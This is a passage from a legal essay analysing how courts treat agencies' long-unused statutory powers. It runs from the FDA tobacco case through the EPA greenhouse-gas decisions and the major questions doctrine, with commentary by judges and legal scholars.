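The FDA had to defend its position in court after Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), an anti-smoking group, petitioned it in May 1977. ASH and thirteen co-petitioners wanted the agency to treat cigarettes as drugs or devices and restrict their sale to pharmacies. They argued that nicotine is addictive and that people smoke to get its effects, so those effects are "intended". The FDA itself adopted a similar argument nineteen years later. Commissioner Kennedy refused the petition, writing that smokers' reasons for smoking were not evidence of what manufacturers intended and that ASH had offered no evidence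 that manufacturers presented cigarettes as affecting the body.

In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal. Judge Tamm traced the agency's focus on manufacturers back to 1934, when its chief told senators that the proposed law would cover a chiropractor's table only if the maker advertised it as a cure. Tamm accepted that consumers' behavior could sometimes prove a manufacturer's intent, but only if they used the product "predominantly and in fact nearly exclusively" for the effect in question, and he doubted that ASH could ever show this for cigarettes. He wrote that expanding the statute, if it needed expansion, was "the job of Congress," and he thought the FDA's view deserved deference because the agency had told Congress about it many times and Congress had not overridden it.

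Tamm added in a footnote that the FDA was not "irrevocably bound" by what it had told Congress and could revise its interpretation if it explained why. The agency did so in 1996. It found that people use tobacco "predominantly or nearly exclusively" for the effects of nicotine, which is almost exactly what Tamm had said a petitioner would need to prove. His opinion is therefore awkward for both sides in the later case, because he used congressional acquiescence to support the FDA's disclaimer but did not think that acquiescence had made the disclaimer permanent.

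### From disclaimer to ratification

O'Connor had to explain why the FDA's disclaimer had become permanent. She reasoned that a law may have several plausible meanings when Congress enacts it, and that later laws can narrow them, especially if the first law is broad and the later ones deal specifically with the subject at hand. She therefore read the 1938 Act together with the tobacco laws and looked for an interpretation that made sense of them all.

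O'Connor then showed that Congress knew of the FDA's position. Officials had stated it at hearings on cigarette bills, and in 1964 the health secretary, Anthony Celebrezze, had urged Congress not to put smoking products under the Act, because doing so might outlaw cigarettes. O'Connor borrowed a remark from *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), in which the Court found that Congress had accepted the tax authorities' refusal to exempt racially discriminatory schools, that it was "hardly conceivable" that any member of Congress had been unaware of what was going on. Tamm had found more direct evidence in a 1965 hearing, where Senator Maurine Neuberger testified that she had asked the FDA's commissioner to act on tobacco and he had refused. She said she had "figured from that additional legislation was needed".

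Congress's knowledge of the FDA's view would show only that Congress tolerated it. But Congress had also passed its own tobacco legislation, which O'Connor thought left no role for the FDA. The 1938 Act requires drugs and devices to carry adequate directions and warnings, so the FDA normally protects consumers largely through labels. The 1965 law prohibited any health statement on a cigarette pack except the one Congress had written. O'Connor conceded that this clause did not necessarily bar the FDA from regulating tobacco in other ways, but she read it together with Congress's repeated interventions against other agencies and a House committee chairman's 1970 remark that Congress must make tobacco policy "and not some agency made up of appointed officials".

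Justice O'Connor concluded that the tobacco laws had "effectively ratified" the FDA's position that it lacked authority to regulate tobacco. The obstacle to the 1996 rule was therefore legislation, which the FDA could not undo by changing its position.

O'Connor said she was not relying on Congress's failure to pass bills that would have given the FDA power over tobacco, or on the FDA's sharp break with its earlier interpretation. She agreed that an agency's first reading of its statute is not "carved in stone" and that agencies need room to adapt. The consistency of the FDA's disclaimers was "not crucial", she wrote, but it strengthened her conclusion about what Congress had understood when it passed the tobacco laws.

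O'Connor had good reason to set the failed bills aside. A member may vote against giving an agency a power out of opposition to the power, a belief that the agency already has it, or dislike of some other part of the bill. A failed bill also has no legal force. But near the end of her opinion, when O'Connor explained why the Court had to respect Congress's "consistent judgment" to deny the FDA this power, she listed the rejected proposals as part of the history that showed that judgment. Her argument rests mainly on the enacted laws, but the failed bills make her reading of those laws seem more natural than it might otherwise.

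### Breyer on the later laws

Breyer pointed out that none of the later laws contains words that bar the FDA from regulating tobacco. The companies themselves denied that those laws had repealed any part of the 1938 Act. He called the later history "critically ambivalent". Congress could have passed the laws either to endorse the FDA's disclaimers or to leave the question of the agency's authority unresolved.

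Breyer thought the clause about cigarette packs was weak evidence that the FDA lacked authority over tobacco. Congress had written it with the FTC in mind, and in 1992 the Supreme Court had interpreted it as forbidding only particular statements on labels. Nobody claimed that the FDA's rule violated it. Congress even stated in the 1969 law that it was neither affirming nor denying the FTC's claim that it could make rules about tobacco. Breyer saw no reason why a clause that Congress had kept narrow for the FTC should bar the FDA from regulating tobacco at all.

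Breyer replied that bills to deny the FDA any power over tobacco had also failed. Members of Congress had introduced several after the agency announced its plan in 1995. Breyer inferred that Congress could not find the votes to settle the matter either way. He also noted that Congress had acted quickly against the product safety commission in 1976 but had enacted nothing against the FDA in more than three years.

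That last contrast is weaker than it looks. The product safety commission had denied having the power, so in 1976 Congress was overruling a judge, not an agency that wanted to regulate. In 1996 President Clinton supported the FDA's rule and could have vetoed a law against it. The rule's opponents would have needed two-thirds of each house to override a veto, so their failure to pass a law is weak evidence of what most members wanted.

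Breyer's best evidence was the FDA Modernization Act of 1997. It provides that nothing in it shall "be construed to affect the question of whether" the FDA has any authority to regulate tobacco, and that the agency must exercise any such authority under the law as it stood the day before enactment. Breyer argued that this was the only time Congress had expressly addressed the FDA's power over tobacco, and that Congress had deliberately left the question open. He wanted to read its silence in the other laws the same way.

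The 1997 clause counts against the majority, since Congress would have had little reason to call the question open if it thought it had already settled the matter. But Congress passed the clause while the tobacco companies' lawsuit was under way, and may have wanted to leave the question to the courts. The clause is poor evidence of what earlier Congresses assumed between 1965 and 1992. Breyer's own warning against using a later Congress's views to interpret an earlier one's work applies here too.

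More fundamentally, the justices disagreed about what can count as law. Breyer accepted that the disclaimers may have helped form the "legislative atmosphere" from which the tobacco laws emerged, but he thought an atmosphere has no legal force unless Congress puts it into words. O'Connor thought an unstated premise could have legal force if the laws made little sense without it. The tobacco laws are a hard case for her view because they make fairly good sense with or without that premise. Congress could have wanted a uniform warning on every pack and still been content for some agency to stop shops from selling cigarettes to children.

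### Were the disclaimers conditional?

Breyer also argued that even if Congress had ratified the FDA's position, it had ratified the position the FDA actually held, including any conditions attached to it. If the agency had disclaimed the power only under certain circumstances, Congress's ratification could not be treated as making that disclaimer permanent and unconditional.

In Breyer's view, the condition was proof that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects, and the FDA obtained it in the early 1990s. In 1972, a Philip Morris scientist had urged executives to think of the cigarette pack as "a storage container for a day's supply of nicotine". R. J. Reynolds researchers wrote that year that nicotine could act as a stimulant, a tranquilizer or an appetite reducer, and that tobacco therefore competed in a sense with certain drugs. As late as 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies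 swore to a House subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Breyer also mentioned the growing scientific consensus that smoking is harmful, and he admitted that a new administration had taken a different attitude.

The agency had given a similar explanation. The FDA's *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996), which set out its legal case, devoted a part to why it was asserting jurisdiction "at this time". In a passage that FindLaw reproduces, the agency wrote that it had last considered the question in the late 1970s and that substantial new evidence had appeared since. If so, the statements of 1983 and 1988 repeated an old conclusion and add little evidence about the meaning of the 1938 Act. They can still matter for ratification, which depends on what Congress heard, regardless of how much thought the agency had given it.

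O'Connor replied that the FDA's position had been "essentially unconditional". She recognized only one exception, for manufacturers who expressly claimed a therapeutic benefit, and cigarette makers still made no such claims in 1996.

The FDA's statements from before 1972 sound conditional. In 1914, 1963 and 1965, the agency said that tobacco was outside the law unless sellers made certain claims. Taken literally, these statements support O'Connor, because sellers had still not made such claims. Widener also quoted the trial judge's observation that no court had ever found an "intended" effect without a manufacturer's claim. Breyer's argument works only if the FDA used "claims" as shorthand for evidence of intent.

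There is a good deal of evidence that it was. The Act says "intended", and the 1963 letter gives the lack of claims as the reason tobacco does not meet the definitions. Kennedy's 1977 refusal cites a lack of evidence of the manufacturers' intent. The FDA told Tamm's court that cigarettes were not drugs without objective evidence that vendors "represent or intend" their use as drugs, and the word "or" would be pointless if only claims counted. A 1976 regulation also allowed the agency to infer a seller's intent from the circumstances of the sale. Breyer also cited Commissioner David Kessler's testimony that the agency had lacked sufficient evidence of intent, but Kessler testified in 1994, after the last of the six laws, so Congress cannot have built on it.

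O'Connor's strongest quotations are from Edwards in 1972 and Brandt in 1983. Edwards told a Senate subcommittee that regulating cigarettes was "to be the domain of Congress" and that any FDA move to label or ban them would contradict Congress's clear intent. Brandt said that his department neither had the authority nor wanted it. New evidence about the manufacturers would not have affected either statement. But in the same testimony Edwards said that cigarettes would be drugs if sellers made medical claims for them, and he cited a 1952 court decision and the likelihood of a ban as further reasons for the disclaimer. Only some of the reasons Edwards gave could change with the facts.

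Edwards and Brandt spoke after Congress had passed the laws of 1965 and 1969, which created the core of the scheme, so their statements cannot have been part of the background to those laws. Edwards expressly based his view of Congress's intent on the 1969 law. Before 1965, Congress had heard mostly conditional statements from the FDA. It had also heard the Surgeon General's unqualified answer to a question about labels and advertising, and Neuberger's recollection that the commissioner had called tobacco "neither a food nor a drug".

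O'Connor's argument is therefore partly circular. Officials concluded from the early laws that Congress had reserved tobacco to itself, and the Court then used the officials' statements to interpret the later laws. The argument can still hold, because a legislature that repeatedly hears its work described this way, and keeps legislating without correcting the description, may well have accepted it. But the ratification then depends mainly on the laws of 1983 to 1992, which required reports, revised warnings, covered smokeless tobacco and put pressure on the states. Those laws are weaker evidence than the full 35 years of legislation that O'Connor described.

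*Tobacco-Free FDA*, the Federalist Society's commentary on Widener's decision, quotes the 1963 letter as typical of eighty years of denials, but Breyer read the letter as conditional.

O'Connor's description fits what Edwards and Brandt said about Congress's role, but it overstates what the FDA said in 1963, 1965 and 1977. She could still answer that ratification depends on how legislators understood the agency. A member of Congress who heard in 1965 that the FDA had no jurisdiction over tobacco "unless it bears drug claims" would probably have planned on the agency leaving ordinary cigarettes alone. He would not have expected the discovery of company documents to change the answer. But the companies had publicly denied what those documents showed, and it seems odd that they should benefit because the proof arrived late.

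### What a disclaimer needs before it binds

All nine justices accepted that the FDA's old interpretation did not itself bar a new one, so the case does not establish that a disclaimer binds the agency that makes it. O'Connor held that Congress had ruled out the new interpretation, not that the FDA had failed to meet the separate legal requirements for changing position. An agency that disclaimed a power only in internal memos, or in letters that no legislator read, differs from the FDA because Congress could not have built on its disclaimer.

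It is also not enough for the legislature to hear the disclaimer and do nothing. O'Connor's argument would not have been available in *Bunte Brothers*, because Congress had not granted the FTC's 1935 request and had passed no later law that depended on whether the agency had the power. The tobacco companies could point to six such laws, at least one of which fit poorly with the way the FDA normally regulates.

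The case leaves open whether ratification would have been enough on its own. O'Connor also relied on the argument about a ban, and on her doubt that Congress would have delegated so important a decision "in so cryptic a fashion". Later courts have cited that doubt more than any other part of the opinion as a precedent for the major questions doctrine. A lawyer who relies only on disclaimers and later legislation has a weaker case than the tobacco companies had.

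The majority also did not decide what happens when a legislature builds on a conditional disclaimer, because it found that the FDA's disclaimers were unconditional. It therefore did not reject Breyer's principle that Congress cannot ratify a position without its conditions, although it disagreed with him about whether the FDA's position had any. The principle seems generally right, provided that the condition was clear enough for legislators to notice.

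Ratification has a drawback that ordinary inferences from practice do not. A cautious official may tell a committee that his agency lacks a power, and if Congress legislates on that basis, his answer can become a limit that only Congress can lift. Congress did so for tobacco in 2009, when it expressly gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, as Tobacco Control Laws notes in its case summary, *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

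## Demanding clearer words for an "unheralded power"

Justice O'Connor doubted that Congress would have delegated the power to regulate tobacco "in so cryptic a fashion". A court can raise the same doubt about any large power that an agency claims under vague language in an old statute, whether or not the legislature has since passed laws that relied on the agency's not using it. A clear-statement rule goes further by requiring the legislature to grant such a power in clear words.

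Such a rule can change the result. In the harbor example, a court could still be 71% confident after 25 storms that the agency has the power to close the port. If it treats the silence only as evidence, it should rule for the agency. A court that demands clear words could accept the same estimate and rule against the agency, because a statute that probably grants a power may not grant it clearly.

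The demand for clearer words took its present form in two Supreme Court cases about greenhouse gases, *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) and *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

### Two permit programs and a threshold that did not fit

The Clean Air Act requires permits for large stationary sources of pollution, such as factories and power plants. Under its Prevention of Significant Deterioration program, a company needs a permit before it builds or modifies a major source in any area that meets, or has not been shown to miss, at least one national air-quality standard. Every part of the country has always qualified. The applicant must analyze the pollution the source will cause and use the "best available control technology" for each regulated pollutant. Title V of the Act also requires a permit to *operate* a major source. This permit generally adds no new limits on pollution but gathers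 all of the source's obligations into one document, with a public hearing and yearly certifications.

Both programs define a major source by tonnage. For construction permits the threshold is 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain kinds of plant. For operating permits it is 100 tons. When the pollutant is soot or sulfur dioxide, the sources that reach these thresholds are big industrial sites. But burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than either, so large office buildings, hotels and shops can reach them too.

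Greenhouse gases came into the Act through cars. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Act's general definition of "air pollutant" includes them. The EPA then found that they endanger public health and welfare, and it set emission standards for new cars from January 2011. Since 1978 it had read "any air pollutant" in the construction program to mean any pollutant that it regulated under the Act. On that reading, the car standards automatically brought greenhouse gases into the permit programs. The EPA estimated what would happen if it applied the statutory thresholds:

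| | Before | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits each year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need operating permits | fewer than 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

The sources newly required to get operating permits would together have faced $147 billion in permitting costs, and companies would have waited up to a decade for permission to build.

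The EPA agreed that Congress could not have wanted this, but it thought the Act required it to cover greenhouse gases. Its "Tailoring Rule" therefore set a threshold of 100,000 tons, up to 1,000 times the statutory one. In the first half of 2011, only sources that already needed a permit for some other pollutant had to control greenhouse gases, and only if they emitted at least 75,000 tons. From July, a source that emitted 100,000 tons of greenhouse gases needed permits for that reason alone. The EPA said it might later lower the threshold to as little as 50,000 tons and promised to take further action on small sources by April 2016.

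Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the EPA could not require a permit because of greenhouse gases alone. He first held that the Act did not compel the EPA's reading. The agency had read "any air pollutant" more narrowly elsewhere in the Act. In a section about visibility, for instance, it counted only pollutants that impair visibility. It could also have left out a pollutant that made the permit programs unworkable. Scalia then held that the Act did not even permit the EPA's reading, because Congress had designed both programs for a fairly small number of large sources. The Tailoring Rule could not fix this problem, he held, because an agency may not replace a clear number in a statute with one it prefers.

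Justice Breyer and three colleagues agreed that 250 tons was far too low a threshold for greenhouse gases and that the Act must contain an unwritten exception. Scalia's exception removed greenhouse gases from "any air pollutant", while Breyer's removed small emitters from "any source". Breyer thought his version better fitted the threshold's purpose. A Senate committee had explained in 1977 that the permit process suited new steel mills but might be unreasonable for a new heating plant at a junior college. Scalia answered that the meaning of "air pollutant" had always varied with its context, but that the 250-ton figure was unambiguous.

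### Age, novelty and size

The passage that later courts quote comes from the middle of Scalia's argument, where he explains why the EPA's reading was impermissible. It is two sentences long, and its phrases concern different things:

| Phrase | Concern | The EPA's claim |
|---|---|---|
| "claims to discover" | Novelty, with a hint that the agency may have invented what it found | The EPA first acted on the claim in 2010 |
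| "a long-extant statute" | Age | The construction program dates from 1977 and the operating program from 1990 |
| "an unheralded power" | Novelty | Nobody had ever needed a permit because of greenhouse gases alone |
| "a significant portion of the American economy" | Size | Millions of shops, offices and apartment buildings |
| "a measure of skepticism" | The result: some degree of doubt | |
| "expect Congress to speak clearly" on matters of "vast" significance | Size again, with a stricter result | Scalia found the text ambiguous at best |

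A statute's age is at best a rough measure of how many occasions an agency has had to use a power, and here it was a poor one. The EPA read the permit programs as covering only pollutants it already regulated, and it did not regulate greenhouse gases until 2011. On that reading, it had no occasion to require permits for them before then.

The two sentences also set different standards. The first describes a typical attitude of doubt, which an agency might overcome with a good argument. The second requires clear words from Congress and doesn't mention the age of the statute or the novelty of the claim, so it would apply equally to an agency that claimed a vast power a week after Congress passed the law. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court used similar language about subsidies under a health insurance law that was only five years old.

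Scalia could have reached the same result without the passage, since every other argument he accepted also weighed against the EPA's reading. He had already written that the strain on government resources was "alone a good reason" to reject it. The agency had also said that the programs, at the statutory thresholds, would be "unrecognizable to the Congress that designed" them. Few agencies make such an admission, and Scalia called the situation "singular". But American lawyers generally treat an alternative ground as part of a court's holding, so later judges could still rely on the passage.

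The other half of the decision better shows how much novelty mattered. Seven justices allowed the EPA to require the best available control technology for greenhouse gases at sources that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants. That use was also new, since it involved the same gases and the same program and began in the same year. But the text was more specific, requiring controls for "each pollutant subject to regulation under" the Act, and the EPA was only "moderately increasing the demands" on companies it already regulated. The two uses were equally new, and the EPA won one and lost the other because of the text and the number of people affected.

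The Court treated the claimed power as large even though it would have covered little additional pollution. The government told the justices that sources that needed permits anyway produced about 83% of greenhouse gases from stationary sources, while the additional ones it wanted to cover produced about 3%. The Center for Progressive Reform's commentary on the ruling, *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, concluded that the EPA's defeat would have little impact, but that nobody yet knew whether Scalia's "choice words" would cause trouble for later climate rules.

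### From skepticism to a test

*West Virginia v. EPA* was a case about power plants and section 111 of the Clean Air Act. Under that section, the EPA identifies the "best system of emission reduction" that has been adequately demonstrated and sets limits based on what a plant could achieve with it. Part (d) applies to existing plants, and only to pollutants that the Act's other main programs do not cover. Chief Justice Roberts (2022) described part (d) as a "gap-filler" that the EPA had used only a handful of times since 1970, for example on acid mist from sulfuric acid production and gases from landfills.

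The EPA used this power in 2015 for the Clean Power Plan. The "system" in the plan had three parts. Coal plants would burn their fuel more efficiently, gas plants would take over some of their production, and wind and solar power would replace some of both. The first part could achieve little because coal plants were already close to their best efficiency. The EPA projected that coal's share of the country's electricity could fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. It set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them just by running more cleanly. Owners would have to produce less electricity, invest in cleaner generation, or buy credits from someone who had cut emissions.

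The plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and a new administration repealed it in 2019. As Justice Kagan noted in her dissent, the industry met the plan's national target anyway, through market forces alone. But an appeals court threw out the repeal in 2021, and the question of the EPA's power went back to the Supreme Court.

Six justices held that the EPA lacked the power. Roberts first asked whether this was an extraordinary case that called for a different approach. He joined phrases that Scalia had used in separate sentences, writing that the EPA had claimed to discover an "unheralded power" in a long-extant statute and that this power represented a "transformative expansion" of its authority. He added that the provision was minor and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar scheme. He then required "clear congressional authorization",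 for which a merely plausible reading of the text was not enough.

Roberts used "transformative" to mean that the EPA had begun to make a different kind of decision, not just a larger one. The agency had based its earlier rules on how cleanly a plant could run, but it based the plan on how much of the country's power should come from coal. Coal plants would also lose some business under an expensive rule of the older kind, but Roberts saw an obvious difference between that side effect and a rule that fixed coal's market share in advance.

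A court has to compare a change with something to call it transformative, and Roberts compared the plan with the EPA's own earlier rules. He rejected the government's argument that a 2005 mercury rule was a precedent. He also quoted Justice Frankfurter's remark from *Bunte Brothers* about officials who would be "alert to exercise" a power. The agency's past conduct was therefore both evidence of what Congress had granted and the baseline for measuring the change. Oddly, this means that if two agencies have identically worded powers, the one that used them boldly in its early years will later face an easier test than the one that was cautious.

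When Roberts turned to the text, he accepted that shifting generation from coal to gas or wind could be called a "system", but he said the word was "an empty vessel" without context. He did not decide whether section 111 covers only measures at individual plants. The EPA lost even though the Supreme Court never said what the phrase means. In *Bunte Brothers*, by contrast, Frankfurter first settled the ordinary meaning of the words.

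Roberts also relied openly on failed bills, something O'Connor had denied doing in the tobacco case. Justice Neil Gorsuch defended Roberts's use of them in a footnote to his concurring opinion, writing that the majority had used the bills only to decide whether the question was a major one, not to interpret the statute. The distinction is fair up to a point, because a failed bill is much better evidence of controversy than of what an earlier law means. But once the controversy makes the question major, the agency needs clearer words in the statute, so the failed bills can still decide the case.

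### Gorsuch's warning sign

Gorsuch, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, compared the major questions doctrine to older clear-statement rules. For example, courts will not apply a statute to past conduct, or let people sue a state under it, unless the legislature has plainly said so. He traced a version of the doctrine to an 1897 case about railroad rates, in which the Supreme Court refused to infer such an important power from "doubtful and uncertain language".

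In Gorsuch's account, an agency needs clear authorization if it claims to resolve a matter of great political significance, to regulate a significant part of the economy, or to intrude on an area that belongs to the states. Age and novelty matter only later, when a court decides whether the authorization is clear. He would have the court consider where the provision sits in the statute, how old the statute is and what problem it focused on, how the agency has interpreted it in the past, and whether the agency has the relevant expertise.

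He accepted that old statutes sometimes apply to situations nobody anticipated. But he thought it might be a "warning sign" if an agency used "an old statute focused on one problem to solve a new and different problem". One of his examples was the federal workplace-safety agency's attempt to require vaccination or testing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The sign depends on the problem being *different* as well as new, and whether it is different depends on how a judge describes the statute. Climate change is a different problem if the Clean Air Act is about smog and soot, but if the Act is about harmful substances that come out of chimneys, carbon dioxide is a new example of the old problem. The 2007 ruling that greenhouse gases are air pollutants supports the second description, although it does not show that Congress wanted the EPA to choose the country's mix of fuels.

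Gorsuch's approach could lead to a different result from Roberts's if the EPA had been shifting generation between power plants since 1971 under the same vague phrase. Under Roberts's approach, the power would no longer be unheralded or transformative, so the EPA might not need clear words. Under Gorsuch's, it would still need them because of the economic stakes. Its long practice would help it meet that requirement, since he gives some weight to interpretations that an agency adopted early and has kept.

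### The reasons for demanding clear words

Gorsuch's main reason is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. The framers deliberately made legislating difficult by requiring both houses to agree and the president to sign, unless a supermajority overrides him, so a new law usually needs broad support and minorities can bargain over its terms. An agency avoids that process if it can find the same law in an old statute. Gorsuch warned that the rules would then change with every new administration, as the EPA's power plant rules had.

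This argument is stronger when the statute is old. When an agency uses a new statute, the legislators who voted for it are mostly still in office and can say whether they meant to allow that use. An agency that relies on a statute from 1970 may have the support of neither the Congress that passed it, which never considered the question, nor the present one, which has considered it and refused to act. But both houses also passed the 1970 law, and a president signed it. If its words cover the new case, a court that reads them narrowly undoes part of what an earlier majority enacted.

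Gorsuch also listed fair notice among the interests at stake, though he said little more about it. He might have had in mind situations like the one in *Utility Air*. Private citizens can sue anyone who violates the Clean Air Act, and penalties can reach $37,500 a day. The owner of a large apartment building would hardly have guessed from a law about major polluters that she needed a permit for her boiler. But this concern is much stronger when an agency punishes past conduct than when it announces a rule for the future, as the Clean Power Plan did. It gave states until 2018 to submit their plans and the industry until 2030 to make the cuts.

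The last reason is that officials who cannot get a new law have a motive to look harder at the old ones, and they may talk themselves into a reading they would once have rejected. Gorsuch thought it "only natural" for officials to take matters into their own hands when Congress seems slow, and he cited a president's statement that he would act on climate change if Congress did not. A court therefore has some reason to distrust a power that an agency finds soon after Congress has refused to grant it. The timing also has an innocent explanation, because a serious new problem tends to produce both bills in Congress and new ideas at the agency.

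### Adler's sliding scale

Jonathan Adler, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, defended the inference from novelty in his 2022 commentary *West Virginia v. EPA*, but not the way Roberts used it. Like Judge Widener in the tobacco case, he starts from the premise that an agency must show that Congress granted the power it claims. If an agency has gone decades without discovering a broad power in its own statute, he thinks that is "telling" evidence that Congress never granted it.

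Adler saw no reason to draw this inference only in major cases. If an agency's history is evidence of what a statute means, it should be evidence in small cases too. He also complained that Roberts had neglected the text, even though good textual arguments against the plan were available, and had made the case depend on a vague judgment about whether the question was major. Adler would replace that threshold with a sliding scale, on which the evidence an agency needs is "proportional to the breadth, scope, and novelty" of the power. He would have courts presume that a long-dormant power does not exist when an agency tries to use it.

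The scale is an improvement in one respect, because an agency would no longer face a sudden jump in the burden of proof when a judge decides that its rule is important enough. It also fits the older cases, in which the weight of silence depended on the circumstances. But Adler goes further than the evidence from silence supports. He would also require courts to read a delegation as covering the problems of its own time, not unforeseen ones. Following this rule strictly would defeat the purpose of deliberately broad definitions, such as the one for drugs in the 1938 Act. He softens the rule by allowing problems "of the sort" that the statute was designed to address, which brings back the difficulty with Gorsuch's warning sign.

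### Heinzerling and the crystal ball

Lisa Heinzerling argued in *The Power Canons* (2017) that the "unheralded power" passage does not describe how Congress behaves. Scalia wrote that the justices *expect* Congress to speak clearly, which is an instruction to legislators, not a finding about what they meant. Congress seldom says explicitly who should resolve a statute's ambiguities, on large questions or small ones, so a court can infer very little from its silence in a particular case.

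According to Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, the instruction is also impossible to follow when the problem is new. Congress would have to foresee that unforeseen problems would arise, describe them clearly in advance, and predict that the agency would use its existing powers to address them. The agency would never have used its powers this way before because the problems had not existed.

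That is a good objection to treating novelty as a sign that an agency lacks a power, because an agency has had no earlier occasion to use its power on a new problem. Heinzerling added that the EPA's claim in *Utility Air* was in one sense not novel, since the agency had applied the construction program to regulated pollutants for decades and was applying the same rule to one more.

Heinzerling also points out that Scalia had earlier taken the opposite position. In *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996), he wrote for a unanimous court that a government agency could interpret the National Bank Act for the first time after more than a century, because "the 100-year delay makes no difference". The agency had decided that late fees on credit cards were a form of interest, which let Citibank charge them to customers in states where they were illegal. But Scalia's reasoning rested on *Chevron*, so the quotation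 lost most of its legal force when the Court overruled that case in 2024. That change doesn't affect Heinzerling's suspicion that judges object to a late discovery only when it leads to more regulation.

Her charge of bias has some support. Officials who dislike regulation can be tempted to find limits in an old statute, just as others can be tempted to find powers. The EPA denied in 2003 that it could regulate greenhouse gases, and the Supreme Court rejected that position in 2007. A rule that requires clear words only for new powers does nothing about such denials. But the rule does not always favor less regulation. Both Roberts and Gorsuch counted *MCI v. AT&T* (1994) among its precedents. In that case, the Court stopped the Federal Communications Commission from using a power to "modify" its requirements to largely abandon the regulation of telephone rates.

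Heinzerling also objected that the rule is unfair to Congress, which passed the Clean Air Act long before the justices announced the rule, and that nobody can predict when a question will count as major. The railroad case Gorsuch cited partly answers the first objection, because it gave legislators some warning that courts might want clear words for very important powers. It gave them no warning that courts would hold a power's novelty against an agency, since the statute in that case was only ten years old. Heinzerling has been largely right about the second objection, and the justices were still divided over the doctrine in the 2026 tariff case.

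*West Virginia* came five years after her article, and her argument about new problems fits it less neatly than it fits *Utility Air*. Climate change was a new problem for the EPA, but the agency could have tried shifting generation away from coal to address older ones. Burning less coal would also have reduced sulfur and mercury emissions, and the EPA had issued rules for power plants under section 111 since 1971. It therefore had some occasions to use the power and did not use it. But scrubbers and similar equipment remove sulfur and mercury at the plant, so the EPA had little reason to try anything more drastic. For carbon dioxide, it concluded that efficiency improvements at the plants would achieve too little.

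## New problems as a reason for new uses of old text

Critics of the Supreme Court's approach think that many "unheralded powers" arose in the same way as the EPA's attempt to shift electricity generation away from coal. An agency faces a problem that did not exist, or that nobody understood, when its statute was new. Its usual methods fail, so it uses its general authority in a new way. If the new problem explains why the agency had not used the power before, its earlier non-use is weak evidence that the legislature never granted the power.

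Justice Breyer reasoned in this way about cigarettes in 2000. Justice Kagan developed the argument much further in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

### Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan (2022), writing for three dissenters, thought the case against the Clean Power Plan was essentially a complaint that generation shifting was too new and too important for Congress to have authorized it in general terms. She answered that Congress uses general terms largely so that agencies can respond to "new and big problems". Legislators often know too little about a technical subject to choose the right measure, and they know they can't predict how the subject will change, so they set the aim and leave the means to an agency with more expertise.

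Her example was the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in section 111. The best system in 1970 was unlikely to be the best in 2015, and Congress must have known that. Newness could therefore be "even required", because an EPA that considered only 1970s methods would not have been following its instructions.

The word "best" shows that Congress expected the EPA's choices to change, but it does not determine which options the EPA may choose from. A restaurant owner who tells the cook to buy the best fish at the market expects the choice to vary. The cook may buy a species the restaurant has never served, but he may not buy beef, even when the beef is better. Kagan needed another reason to think that generation shifting was one of the permitted options.

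Justice Kagan found evidence about the EPA's range of choices in the history of the text. In 1977 Congress told the agency to select the best "technological" system for new plants but left that word out for existing ones. A House committee explained that controls on existing plants were "not necessarily technological". In 1990 Congress dropped the word for new plants as well. Other parts of the Clean Air Act still limit the agency to some form of "technology". This evidence is better than the argument based on the word "best", because it concerns the range of choices, and Chief Justice Roberts left that point undecided.

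Kagan also disputed how new the plan was. A 2005 mercury rule had let power plants trade emission allowances, and the EPA had set stricter limits than it otherwise could have because plants that could not afford scrubbers could shift generation instead. She added that a conventional rule requiring plants to capture their carbon would have moved far more electricity production away from coal than the plan did. If she is right, a method's novelty is a poor guide to the size of its effects.

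She did not think that courts should accept every new use of an old statute, and she agreed that an agency's longstanding practice can help show what its statute means. In her account, the agencies in the earlier cases lost because the powers they claimed did not fit their statutes or their expertise. The FDA's claim over cigarettes and the EPA's claim over small emitters clashed with other parts of their statutes. Other agencies had moved into fields where they had no expertise, as when the Attorney General tried to decide what counts as proper medical care. On this view, a court should look for this kind of misfit. Novelty may lead a court to suspect one, but a new use can still fit the statute.

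### Rules that no agency could have made earlier

Legal requirements can also delay an agency's first use of a power. Deacon and Litman (2023) point out in *The New Major Questions Doctrine* that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to show a rational connection between the facts it has found and the rule it makes. An agency that regulates a danger before it has evidence of the danger will lose in court, however broad its statute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, could not have required vaccination against COVID-19 in 2015, when neither the disease nor the vaccine existed. In the harbor example, this situation corresponds to a port that has never had a serious storm. The agency has had no occasion to use the power, so its non-use does not change the probability that it has the power.

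According to University of Michigan law professors Deacon and Litman, an agency can also have its first occasion to use a power when a court blocks its usual method, when another agency's new rule forces it to adjust, or when an industry changes. The facts may also stay the same while knowledge of them improves, as happened with nicotine.

The problem of applying old statutes to new facts predates the current dispute. Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, linked it to political polarization, which makes it harder for the parties to agree on new laws. A review of their article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, begins with the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899. Congress passed the Act to protect shipping, and it prohibited throwing "refuse matter" into navigable waters without a permit. For about two-thirds of a century, officials applied it largely as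 that purpose suggested. Then Americans began to worry about pollution. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that "refuse matter" included aviation gasoline that had leaked into a Florida river, and in 1970 President Nixon used the Act to set up a permit system for industrial waste.

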